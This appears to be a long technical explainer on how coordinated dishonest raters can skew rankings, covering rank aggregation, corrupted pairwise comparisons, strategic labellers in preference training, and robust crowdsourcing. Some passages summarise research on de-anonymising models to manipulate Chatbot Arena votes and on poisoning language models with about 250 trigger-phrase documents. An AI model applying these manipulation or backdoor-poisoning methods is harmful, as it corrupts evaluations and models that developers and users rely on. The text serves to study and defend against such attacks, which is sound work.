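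J5's row can look normal even when its scores are false. Its honest scores were 71, 66, 58 and 45, and the company can reassign the same four numbers to X, Y, Z and W. The row then passes any range check and has the same mean and spread as before. After ranking, every row contains the ranks 1 to 4 exactly once, so a false rank is never an outlier. Bounded influence limits how far J5 can move the totals, but it doesn't help the evaluator detect that J5 has moved them.

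The mean of the raw scores would not help, since X would win by 60.2 to 58.2. A trimmed mean would help if the evaluator first multiplied J3's scores by ten. The trimmed mean would then drop J5's 45 for W and keep W ahead by 79 to 74.3.

The evaluator could also look for judges that disagree with the rest. J5 puts W last, while every other judge puts it first or second. But this check might wrongly flag J4, which ranks honestly and still disagrees with the majority.

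### Counting the raters

With m items, a rater can put W at most m − 1 places above or below X. One rater can therefore change the difference between the rank sums of W and X by at most 2(m − 1), which is 6 for four items. J5 changed it by only 4, because its honest order had W one place above X. If W leads by D, erasing the lead takes at least D/(2(m − 1)) dishonest raters.

This limit grows with the number of items, but the lead under honest rankings may not. Suppose all n raters honestly put W first and X second, so W leads by n. Each rater who instead puts X first and W last reduces that lead by m, so X wins if more than n/m raters do this. The table shows how many of 101 raters must rank dishonestly for X to win.

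| Items | Rank sum | Median rank or pairwise majority |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51 | 51 |
| 4 | 26 | 51 |
| 10 | 11 | 51 |
| 20 | 6 | 51 |

With 20 items, six dishonest raters can outvote 95 honest ones who all rank item W one place above item X. The six can rank X first and W last, with the other 18 items in between, while the honest raters can't widen their one-place gap without misreporting their opinion of X.

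A similar count works for two lists of scores. Suppose that model B is better than model A, and that an honest score for B beats an honest score for A with probability p. Someone replaces a randomly chosen share e of B's scores with the lowest values. These false scores lose every comparison, so B's expected share of wins falls from p to (1 − e)p. The lead disappears when this equals 1/2, which gives

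e = 1 − 1/(2p).

If the attacker also replaces the same share of A's scores with the highest values, B can win a comparison only when neither score has been replaced, so the condition becomes (1 − e)²p = 1/2, or e = 1 − 1/√(2p).

| p | Share of B's scores alone | Share of each list, if both are corrupt |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50% | 29.3% |
| 0.90 | 44.4% | 25.5% |
| 0.75 | 33.3% | 18.4% |
| 0.60 | 16.7% | 8.7% |
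| 0.51 | 2.0% | 1.0% |

The top row matches the breakdown points of the Hodges–Lehmann estimator for the difference between two models. An evaluator who relies on those figures assumes that the better model wins every comparison. When the models are closer, fewer coordinated raters can overturn the result, and these are usually the cases evaluators care about most.

An attacker who can choose which of B's scores to replace needs to replace even fewer. The best targets are the highest scores, because they win the most comparisons. Each replacement removes at most one score's wins, so the attacker must replace at least a fraction p − 1/2 of B's scores. If the scores are normally distributed, replacing the highest ones comes close to this minimum, requiring about 26% of B's scores at p = 0.75 and 10% at p = 0.6.

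### Independence, timing and the item set

The classical results assume independent entries, corruption that does not depend on the data, and a fixed set of items. Coordinated raters can violate all three assumptions.

Independent errors partly cancel. If ten raters rank four items at random, their combined effect on the difference between W's and X's rank totals is zero on average, with a standard deviation of about 5.8. Ten raters who all put X first and W last shift that difference by 30 in X's favour. With a thousand raters, the standard deviation is 58 and the coordinated shift is 3,000, because the standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of raters while the coordinated shift grows in proportion to that number.

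Random votes can still change a ranking when items are closely matched. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of Chatbot Arena in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

Huber's model also assumes that the false values are chosen before anyone sees the honest ones. J5's false order worked because the other four judges left W only 2 ahead, and J5 could give X a lead of up to 3. A rater who sees the other scores can therefore be honest except when a lie will change the winner. If that happens in only 5% of contests, a check of the rater's average agreement with others will show little wrong.

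An extra item can reverse a rank-sum result, as the earlier example with item C showed, and competitors on a leaderboard often decide which items to enter. According to Huang and colleagues, other researchers found that private testing on Chatbot Arena let large developers report only the best-performing versions of their models. If a developer tests ten equally good versions and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average, even if every voter is honest.

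### Corrupted pairwise comparisons

Many evaluations collect comparisons between two items instead of full rankings. *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal, Agarwal et al., 2020) studies how much corruption such data can tolerate. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that each item in a pair wins is proportional to its strength. The attacker knows all the strengths and honest results, and can change, delete or add results for some of the pairs.

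In one example, the evaluator has results for seven pairs among five items. The attacker changes all three results that compare item 1 or 2 with item 3, 4 or 5.

| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True strength | 7 | 14 | 14 | 14 | 21 |
| Apparent strength afterwards | 14 | 28 | 8 | 8 | 12 |

Item 2 rises to first place and item 1 goes from last to second. The three false results fit the four honest ones perfectly, so no consistency test could detect the change. For example, item 5 should beat item 3 in 60% of comparisons, which matches 12/(12 + 8).

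Agarwal and colleagues prove exactly when an evaluator can rule this out. Given unlimited comparisons of each pair, the data determine the items' true strengths if and only if honest pairs outnumber corrupt ones for every possible division of the items into two groups. The count for each division includes only the compared pairs that have one item in each group.

A leaderboard with two loosely connected groups is therefore easy to corrupt. Suppose it compares 50 chat models with one another and 50 coding models with one another, but only three pairs match a chat model with a coding model. An attacker who corrupts two of those three pairs makes it impossible to tell how the groups compare, although almost all the data are uncorrupted.

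Choosing pairs at random avoids such weak points. The evaluator can then recover the strengths if slightly less than a quarter of each item's pairs are corrupt, but not if slightly more than a quarter are. The threshold is a quarter because, when the items are split into equal halves, about half of each item's pairs link it to the other half, and the attacker has to corrupt half of those.

Finding the strengths in a reasonable time is harder. Agarwal and colleagues propose an efficient algorithm that checks whether results around a cycle agree. If item 1 beats item 2 by two to one, and item 2 beats item 3 by two to one, item 1 should beat item 3 by four to one. If items 1 and 3 split evenly instead, at least one of the three results is corrupt. The algorithm looks for a set of pairs whose removal eliminates all such contradictions. It provably tolerates a share of corruption of order log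 d/log n, where n is the number of items and d is the average number of opponents per item. If d grows only as fast as log n, this share falls towards zero as n increases.

Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine (2022), in *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, assume instead that some voters are dishonest, can coordinate, and know the items' true strengths, the honest votes and the algorithm. Datar and colleagues show that Rank Centrality, a popular method, fails against such voters. It models a walk between items that tends to move towards winners, and takes the share of time spent at each item as that item's strength. If a constant share of voters always choose the weaker item, then for some sets of true strengths the error does not disappear, however many items and votes there are. In a simulation with 200 items, the final order was almost unrelated to the true one when about 30% of voters did this.

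Their own algorithm compares voters' answers about each item with the median answers, and removes voters when too many of them deviate in the same way. In theory it tolerates any share of dishonest voters below one half. No method can tolerate a share of one half or more, because at one half either group of voters could be the honest one. The limit on breakdown points has the same explanation.

| What is corrupt | Method | Tolerated share |
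|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen pairs of items, with results picked by the attacker | Any, with unlimited computing time | Just under 1/4 of each item's pairs |
| The same, with few opponents per item | Agarwal and colleagues' efficient algorithm | Falls towards 0 as items are added |
| The same, with many opponents per item | Agarwal and colleagues' efficient algorithm | A constant share |
| Voters | Rank Centrality | No constant share |
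| Voters | Datar and colleagues' algorithm | Any share below 1/2 |

The limit for voters is higher because the evaluator assigns voters to pairs at random. Each pair then gets roughly the same share of dishonest voters, and the attacker cannot concentrate them on the comparisons that matter most.

These guarantees are of little use for leaderboards of realistic size. With the cautious thresholds in the proof, the faster version of Datar and colleagues' algorithm would remove no raters unless there were more than about 10²¹ items. In their experiments, they therefore used looser thresholds, which the proof does not cover. With these thresholds, the algorithm's error was about half that of Rank Centrality under the attack that worked best against the algorithm.

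### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, whose votes have no magnitude, shows how much protection ordinal data offer in practice.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes simulations on about 1.7 million past votes. The researchers could identify most of the anonymous models from their answers with more than 95% accuracy. They then measured how many votes for or against a model would change its position.

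| Simulated move | Votes needed | Model's existing votes | Votes needed as a share of existing votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st to 2nd | 557 | 14,514 | 3.8% |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 20,071 | 3.5% |
| 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 77,509 | 4.0% |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 47,703 | 6.6% |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 2,443 | 15.6% |

Six of the eight one-place moves among the top five models took fewer than 1,000 votes. The other two took 1,236 and 3,125. Models near the bottom were easier to move, mainly because they had fewer votes.

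Visitors cannot choose which two models they see, so a target model rarely appears. The simulated attacker had to submit about 45,000 prompts to cast the 696 votes that moved the second-placed model to the top. The extra prompts add to the work of an attack and make it easier to notice.

Min and colleagues found that an attacker can also raise a model's rating by voting in battles that don't include it, because Bradley–Terry ratings depend on the whole network of results. If X often beats U, votes that raise U's rating also raise X's. In their simulations, 20,000 new votes raised a target model by about four places on average when the attacker used only that model's battles, and by about ten places when the attacker used all battles. The target rose by five or six places even when it appeared in none of the new battles. Adding 100,000 honest votes from other users reduced the gains by only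 about one place.

The vote counts in the two studies are not directly comparable, because Min and colleagues count every battle the attacker takes part in. By that measure, the move from second to first place in the other study took 45,000 votes rather than 696. A few hundred votes can shift a model's place, but Min and colleagues' larger gains took thousands.

Both teams told the platform about the problem in 2024, and neither tested attacks on the live leaderboard. The platform already had bot protection, limits on how often people could vote and a system to detect malicious users. While working with the first team, it began to add logins and a further test for bots. The researchers estimated that an attack would cost about $440 if there were no defences, almost all of it for learning to recognise the target model. Logins and voting limits raise this cost because the attacker needs many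 accounts. But the researchers concede that someone with enough money could hire many real people to vote, which no detection system is likely to catch.

The defences that Min and colleagues tested only partly worked. Suspending users who repeatedly cast the same vote removed 80% of the gain from one crude attack. A statistical test for unusual voting patterns caught some attacks but missed most of the manipulation once the simulated attacker mixed in ordinary votes. A third defence discarded votes that contradicted the models' past results. At its strictest setting, it ignored any win by a model with less than a 30% chance of winning, but the two strongest attacks still gained six or seven places. If one model should beat another 71% of the time, this filter also discards the 29% of genuine votes that favour the weaker model, and it makes it harder for an improved model to rise.

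At the time of the first study, the platform knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard, but the incentives to do so have since grown. The platform is now a company called Arena, and its paid evaluations had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). In October it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion (*AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*, 2026). It now also measures factual accuracy and how well AI agents perform tasks such as coding.

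Arena still ranks models by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to votes. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a public model joins the leaderboard once its rating is stable, which takes at least 1,000 votes and usually more. For a model with 1,000 votes, 50 false votes would be 5% of the total, a larger share than the one that moved the second-placed model to the top in the simulation.

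Researchers have also successfully attacked distributed training schemes in which participants exchange only rankings.

### Why a small contamination fraction can mislead

The number of coordinated votes should be compared with the amount of honest data that affects the contested result. The 696 votes in the simulation were 3.5% of one model's votes but only 0.04% of all votes. If the platform added hundreds of new models and millions of votes on them, the second percentage would shrink, but overtaking the top model might be no harder.

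Training data provide a more extreme case. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on up to 260 billion tokens (short pieces of text). They added 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

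| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned documents that sufficed | 250 | 250 |
| Share of all training tokens | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |

Earlier work assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, that would be about 155,000 documents of the average length Souly and colleagues used. A developer who considered the attack unrealistic on that basis would have overestimated the number of documents needed by a factor of about 600.

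A likely reason is that the clean documents do not contain the phrase, so they provide no evidence about how the model should respond to it. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models to refuse harmful requests, they again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the effect of the poisoning in one of their tests.

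A rank sum is less vulnerable in this respect because, if more honest raters score the same items and their preferences stay the same, W's lead grows in proportion, and so does the number of dishonest raters needed to reverse it. Honest scores for other items do not protect W in this way. An evaluator should therefore report how many false entries would change a particular result, not only what share of the whole table could be false.

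### Finding the fewest raters who decide the result

Huang and colleagues search for this number in vote data. They start with the models whose ratings are closest together and estimate how much each vote affects the gap between two models. They then remove the most influential votes and recalculate all the ratings. If the order changes, it depended on that small set of votes. A search of about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a personal computer.

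The table shows how many votes they had to remove to change the top model or team.

| Data | Removed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Basketball games (NBA) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Vision Arena, human votes | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
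| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, the two votes were defeats of one version of GPT-4 by models in 43rd and 45th place. Removing them was enough to move it past another version of GPT-4 into first place, even though each vote's pull on a rating has an upper limit. That pull is proportional to the difference between the outcome and the predicted probability, so surprising results have the most influence. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, a defeat pulls its rating down 19 times as hard as a win pulls it up.

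The result shows that the two versions were practically tied, not that anyone cast those votes dishonestly or that the original order was wrong. Confidence intervals did not always reveal such near-ties. In some of the datasets, a model that was the sole leader even after allowing for random error lost that position when Huang and colleagues removed a small share of the votes.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is less sensitive because it uses expert voters and carefully designed questions. It also compares only six models, which may be further apart in performance. Rankings based on human votes were not consistently more or less sensitive than those based on AI judges.

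Their method uses an approximation to choose which votes to remove, so it can miss some fragile results. Any change it does find is certain, because they recalculate the ratings exactly.

For a rank sum, the evaluator can find the exact number of raters needed to overturn the result. For each rival, the evaluator lists how many places each rater puts the winner above that rival, then removes or changes the raters' rows, starting with those who favour the winner most, until the rival leads. With a small panel, the evaluator can also try every combination. The table shows how many raters it takes to overturn W's win in the honest matrix, where X is W's closest rival.

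| Change to a judge's row | Rank sum | Median rank or pairwise majority |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it | 4 | 4 |
| Swap W and X | 2 | 2 |
| Replace it with any order | 1 | 2 |

An audit that only removes judges would make W's lead look safe, although one false ranking can overturn it. Removal is the right test for an evaluator who worries that a few careless raters decided the result, but one who suspects manipulation should test replacing judges' rankings with false ones. The same distinction applies to votes between two models. Reversing a vote usually has about twice the effect of removing it, because it takes the win from one model and gives it to the other.

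The evaluator can compare the number of raters needed to overturn a result with the number one party could control. If the same company supplies two of the five judges, then under all three rules W's first place depends on that company's honesty. On a public website, the evaluator would instead use the number of votes one person could cast undetected.

The audit can also show which raters to investigate. In the matrix with J5's false order, X leads by 17 to 16. Only removing J5 puts W ahead, by 15 to 13. Removing J4 gives a tie, and removing any other judge leaves X in front. But an honest order that put W last would produce the same table, so the evaluator needs evidence from outside the matrix, such as a trusted check of W, to find out whether J5's order is false.

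## Rules and checks that work against strategic raters

A rule is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting, whatever the other raters do. Rank sums are not strategyproof. A rater who wants X to win and already ranks it first can help it further by moving its strongest rival, W, from second place to last, which voting theorists call burying.

Suppose three raters honestly prefer W, X, Y, Z, in that order, and two prefer X, W, Y, Z. The table shows the rank sums as more of them lie.

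| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five are honest | 18 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| The two bury W | 14 | 17 | 12 | 7 |
| The two bury W and the three bury X | 14 | 11 | 15 | 10 |

If only the two lie, they get the winner they want. If the other three lie in response, Y wins, although all five raters prefer both W and X to Y.

### Burying in reward-model training

Developers can create this incentive without choosing a rank-based rule. They usually pool comparisons from many people and fit one reward to each answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this ranks the answers by Borda count, which they define as the average probability that people prefer an answer to the others.

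At the best fit, each answer's predicted wins match its observed wins, apart from a small correction that keeps the rewards finite. An answer's predicted wins rise with its reward, so answers with more observed wins get higher rewards. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each answer any reward.

An annotator who wants X to beat W can therefore bury W by also voting against it in comparisons with Y and Z. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this gives annotators a reason to misreport.

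Honest annotators can also get a bad result, because the Borda count does not reflect how strongly they feel. In an example from the same paper, most customers of a college-admissions chatbot have high incomes and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, which harms the low-income minority far more than it benefits the majority.

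### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

No other way of combining the rankings would remove the incentive to lie completely. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to any rule that meets three conditions:

- It always picks exactly one winner, without using chance.
- At least three items can win.
- Raters may have any order of preference.

Under such a rule, either one rater always decides the winner or some rater can sometimes gain by misreporting. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* states the theorem in this form. Allan Gibbard proved it first, in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), and Mark Satterthwaite published an independent proof in 1975. Gibbard derived the theorem from a more general result about all voting systems that do not use chance. That result also covers systems in which raters give scores, so returning to raw scores does not avoid the problem.

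The theorem does not show how often a rater can gain by lying. A rater usually needs to know roughly what the others will report, and a lie based on a wrong guess can backfire, as it did when both groups buried their rivals. But a public leaderboard gives an attacker much of this information.

Dropping any one of the three conditions makes strategyproof rules possible. With only two items, for example, majority vote is strategyproof, because a false vote can only help the item the rater likes less.

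### When the median is strategyproof

The median is strategyproof when raters choose a single number and each wants the result close to their own ideal. Suppose five people decide how much risk a model's answers may carry, on a scale from 0 to 100, and their ideals are 20, 35, 50, 70 and 90. The median is 50.

The person whose ideal is 70 would like a higher result. Reporting 100 leaves the median at 50, and reporting 30 lowers it to 35, further from 70. No report gives this person a better result than the truth, and the same reasoning applies to the other four. Under the mean, reporting 100 instead of 70 would raise the result from 53 to 59.

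This argument requires single-peaked preferences, meaning that a rater likes the result less the further it is from their ideal. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, showed that if raters report only their ideals, every rule that is strategyproof and efficient and treats all raters alike takes the median of the reports, possibly with some fixed numbers included alongside them. A developer who wants cautious results could include two zeros in advance. The seven numbers would then be 0, 0, 20, 35, 50, 70 and 90, with a median of 35, and still no rater could gain by lying.

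Groups cannot gain by lying either. The median will rise above 50 only if someone whose ideal is 50 or lower reports a number above 50, and that person ends up with a worse result. But a company that controls three of the five reports can set the median wherever it likes without lying about what it wants.

The median loses this protection when raters care about which item wins. Suppose three judges score two items, and the item with the higher median score wins.

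| | W | X |
|---|---|---|
| J1 | 70 | 75 |
| J2 | 90 | 60 |
| J3 | 45 | 40 |
| Median | 70 | 60 |
| Median if J1 gives W a 0 | 45 | 60 |

J1 slightly prefers X and can make X win by giving W a false 0. Because J1 wants X to win, any score for W below X's suits J1 best. The lie would be pointless if J1 only wanted W's score to be close to 70. The same trick can work on median ranks when there are enough items.

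Strategyproof rules also don't guarantee accurate scores. A company that wants its own product to get the highest possible score, 100, reports 100 under the median rule. That report is truthful about what the company wants but contains no information about the product's quality.

### Training on feedback from strategic labellers

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) considers labellers (people who compare answers for training) who want to influence the final model. Each labeller's reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features, and the developer wants to maximise the average reward over all labellers.

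In one of their examples, labeller 1 values only the first of two features, say detail, and labeller 2 values only the second, say clarity. Answer P has 0.5 of each, while answer Q has 0.75 of detail and no clarity. Labeller 1 pretends to dislike clarity as much as labeller 2 likes it.

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| True value to labeller 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| True value to labeller 2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| True total | 1.00 | 0.75 |
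| Value that labeller 1 reports | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total with the false report | 0.50 | 0.75 |

A method that maximises the total will select Q, so labeller 1 gains 0.25 and labeller 2 loses 0.50. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, which maximises the reward of the worst-off labeller.

The damage from a single liar can be much larger. Suppose ten labellers each value answer P at just under 1 and answer Q at 0, while an eleventh values P at 0 and Q at 0.01. Q also has a decorative border, which nobody cares about, but the eleventh labeller pretends to value it at 10. Q then wins on reported value, and the true total value of the winning answer falls from almost 10 to 0.01.

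This second example works only because the method lets one labeller claim a preference ten times as strong as anyone else's. Scaling all labellers' preferences to the same strength would prevent it. But the lie about clarity would still succeed, with 0.53 for Q and 0.50 for P.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, no fully strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best possible total reward. Suppose each of five labellers has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to that labeller and almost nothing to the others, and a compromise answer is worth 0.99 to all five. The compromise totals 4.95, and each favourite totals about 1. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof method must either follow one labeller or choose between two fixed answers. Following one labeller selects that labeller's favourite, which gives about a fifth of the best total.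 The two fixed answers may both be nearly worthless to everyone. Choosing among such methods at random does not improve the guarantee.

### A median of labellers' preferences

To avoid this limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues add an assumption about which models are possible. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, works as follows:

1. For each labeller, estimate the weight on each feature from that labeller's own comparisons. These are the maximum likelihood estimates, or MLEs.
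2. Put a confidence region around each labeller's estimates.
3. For each feature, take the median weight over all labellers. Do this for every combination of weights within the confidence regions, which gives a set of possible medians.
4. Judge each candidate model by its lowest average reward over this set.
5. Choose the model for which this lowest reward is highest.

The extra assumption is that the developer can set each feature independently of the others, so the average feature values that models can reach fill a box. If the developer knows the weights exactly, the best model sets each feature to its maximum when the median weight is positive and to its minimum when it is negative. A majority of raters then decides whether each feature is set high or low, so no rater gains by lying.

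In the example with P and Q, this assumption fails because more detail comes with less clarity. Labeller 1 lied about clarity only to get more detail. If the developer could maximise detail and clarity separately, Labeller 1 would gain nothing by lying. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) also describes strategyproof rules for several dimensions, under the similar condition that preferences about one dimension do not depend on the others.

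In practice, the weights are only estimates, and an estimation error can turn a small positive weight into a negative one. This leaves some incentive to lie. With d features and n comparisons per labeller, the gain from lying is at most of order κ√(d/n), where κ is small if the labeller's comparisons cover all the models that training could produce. If labellers are honest, the loss of average reward is at most of order

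√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

leaving out logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the best model. The same bound holds if labellers follow any strategy that is always at least as good for them as the alternatives.

Adding labellers shrinks the first term but increases the second, unless each labeller also makes more comparisons. For both terms to shrink at the same rate, n has to grow as k³, so ten times as many labellers would each need to make a thousand times as many comparisons.

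The first term also relies on the median weight approaching the mean weight as more labellers join. This happens if the weights are spread symmetrically, but not if they are skewed. Suppose 80% of labellers give a feature a weight of −1 and 20% give it a weight of 10. The mean is 1.2 and the median is −1, however many labellers there are. As in the Pell Grant example, the median rule would remove the information that the minority needs.

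### Voting on each question

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) also assumes that people's preferences are weighted sums of features, but it treats every question the finished model will face as a choice between two answers. Each person's preferences determine a vote on each question. A rule for choosing answers from these votes is strategyproof if an extra vote for an answer never makes that answer less likely. Exaggerating a preference achieves nothing, because every vote has the same size.

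One such rule, random dictatorship, picks a person at random for each question and gives that person's preferred answer. On the honest matrix of five judges, it would choose W with probability 4/5 and X with probability 1/5. If J5 falsely ranked X first, the probabilities would become 3/5 and 2/5. A single model can give everyone the same average benefit as this lottery, either exactly or as closely as desired, so the developer doesn't need a separate model for each person.

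Ordinary training on pooled comparisons approaches a strategyproof rule of this kind if labellers are perfectly consistent and the finished model faces the same mix of questions as in training. The finding that such training rewards burying depends on a different use of the learned rewards. Siththaranjan and colleagues assume that the developer searches for the answer with the highest reward, so a few false votes against W can change which answer comes first. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the model chooses each answer with the probability that the learned preferences imply, so a false vote mainly moves the model towards an answer the voter likes less. Developers who train a model to maximise reward are closer to the first case.

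Random dictatorship can also lose almost all the possible benefit when a few people care strongly about something and a large majority slightly prefers the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the rule on human choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the last from 2,387 annotators. The loss was limited on all four datasets because they did not contain this pattern. On the chatbot data, both the rule and ordinary training still left some people worse off than if the model had answered at random.

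An evaluator can also try to pay raters for honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that encourage truthful reports even when nobody can check the answers directly. In an output-agreement scheme, for example, raters earn money when their answers match. But raters can collude on a false answer, and a small payment will not influence a company that expects to earn far more from a higher place on a leaderboard.

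### When honest raters may be a minority

Strategyproof rules remove the reward for lying, but they do not protect against raters who lie anyway or one party with many accounts. Medians, majority votes and MANDERA all fail once most raters are dishonest. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) shows why no analysis of the matrix can solve this problem.

Suppose two judges are honest and two are not. The dishonest judges copy the honest scores but swap W's with Z's and X's with Y's.

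| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| A2 | 82 | 74 | 65 | 40 |
| B1 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| B2 | 40 | 65 | 74 | 82 |

The two groups have the same averages and the same spread, and their members agree with each other equally well. If the B judges were honest and the A judges had copied them, the matrix would be the same. Any rule that uses only the matrix must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

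Dishonest raters can do this whenever at most half of the raters are honest. If only 20% are honest, the others can form four false groups, each as large as the honest group and each with its own permutation.

The evaluator can break the tie with information from outside the matrix. If the evaluator personally scores Z and gives it 45, the A judges are probably the honest ones. A trusted check is a score that the evaluator assigns personally or gets from a source known to be honest.

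### Finding the honest group

In a large dataset, each rater scores only a few items, so two raters may have no items in common. Steinhardt and colleagues give an algorithm for this case. Suppose n raters score m items, a share α of the raters is honest, and the evaluator wants to find the best share β of the items. The algorithm takes five steps:

1. Assign raters to items at random, so that each rater scores about k items.
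2. After all the ratings are in, obtain trusted checks of some random items.
3. For every rater, estimate which items that rater would put in the top share β.
4. Score each rater's estimated list against the trusted checks, and keep the αn raters whose lists score highest.
5. Average their lists and turn the average into a single list. This step involves some randomness, so the evaluator uses a second set of trusted checks to reject a bad result and try again.

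In the third step, the algorithm chooses the table that agrees best with the observed ratings, subject to two limits. The table has one row per rater, and each entry is a number between 0 and 1 that shows how strongly the rater's list includes an item.

The first is a limit on the table's nuclear norm, which favours tables with few underlying patterns. Honest raters roughly agree on the best items, so ideally their rows are identical and form a single pattern. The limit lets the algorithm fill in one honest rater's list using ratings from other honest raters. But it also lets dishonest raters influence the honest rows, and most of the proof shows that this influence is small.

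The second limit allows each row to include at most a share β of the items. Without it, a dishonest rater could give top scores to half the items and have more influence than honest raters who give top scores to only 10%. Like a rank transform, this limit reduces the effect of strict and lenient raters. Honest raters can use a different scale from the evaluator's, as long as they score one item higher than another, on average, when the evaluator considers it clearly better.

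Trusted checks work better here than test questions mixed into the raters' tasks, because raters who recognise the test questions can answer those honestly and lie about everything else. If the evaluator chooses the items to check at random after everyone has finished, raters can't know in advance which answers will be checked.

A few checks may be enough to tell an honest list from a false one. Suppose two groups propose different lists of good items, and 90% of the items in the honest group's list are good, compared with 50% in the false list. If the evaluator checks six random items from each list and picks the list with more good ones, the choice is right about 94% of the time. If 70% of the items in the false list are good, the evaluator needs to check about 20 items from each list to be as reliable. Picking the false list by mistake then also does less harm, because more of its items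 are good.

### The cost in ratings and checks

Quality runs from 0 to 1, and ε is the amount by which the average quality of the chosen items may fall short of the best possible average. Steinhardt and colleagues prove that, when there are as many raters as items, the algorithm succeeds with 99% probability if each rater scores on the order of 1/(βα³ε⁴) items and the evaluator obtains on the order of log(1/(αβε))/(βε²) trusted checks. The table shows how these numbers change.

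| Change | Ratings per rater | Trusted checks |
|---|---|---|
| Half the honest share α | 8 times as many | Slightly more |
| Half the share β of items wanted | Twice as many | About twice as many |
| Half the permitted error ε | 16 times as many | About 4 times as many |
| Twice as many items and raters | No change | No change |
| Twice as many items, same raters | Twice as many | No change |

The number of trusted checks needed does not grow with the size of the dataset, so the same number is enough for a hundred thousand items or a hundred million.

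The required number of ratings per rater is much less practical. Suppose 40% of raters are honest, the evaluator wants the best 10% of items, and the permitted error is 0.1. If the unspecified constants are 1, each rater has to score about 1.6 million items and the evaluator needs about 5,500 trusted checks. If only 20% of raters are honest, each rater has to score 12.5 million items.

These numbers are sufficient for the proof, but fewer ratings may be enough. Steinhardt and colleagues suspect that their formula for ratings is far from optimal and suggest that log(1/α)/(min(α, β)ε²) might be achievable, which would be about 900 ratings per rater in the same example. They leave open whether any algorithm achieves it. The number of trusted checks is close to the minimum when the honest share is no larger than the share of items wanted.

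The proof also assumes that honest raters make independent errors. People who work separately may come close to this, but the largest group of AI judges that agree may do so only because they share a bias. Trusted checks can reveal that bias, but if every group is biased, the evaluator can only choose the least biased one.

### Estimating reliability without trusted checks

If most raters are honest, the evaluator may not need trusted checks. In *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, Ma and Olshevsky (2020) estimate each rater's reliability from how often raters agree. They assume that an honest rater answers every question correctly with the same probability, and that honest raters make mistakes independently.

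On yes-or-no questions, a rater who is right with probability p has skill s = 2p − 1, which is 1 for a perfect rater and 0 for one who guesses. If two honest raters have skills s₁ and s₂, they agree with probability (1 + s₁s₂)/2. For example, raters who are right 90% and 80% of the time have skills of 0.8 and 0.6. They agree on 74% of questions, and 2 × 0.74 − 1 = 0.48 = 0.8 × 0.6. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 therefore turns every entry in the table of agreements into the product of two skills, so the evaluator can divide an entry by one rater's skill to estimate the other's.

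Dishonest raters can put any values in their own rows and columns of this table. The algorithm therefore estimates each rater's skill from many partners, drops the F highest and F lowest estimates, and averages the rest. It repeats this until the skill estimates stop changing. When the raters vote on an answer, the vote of a rater who is right with probability p gets a weight of log(p/(1 − p)). A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, more than the combined 1.79 of two raters who are right 80% and 60% of the time.

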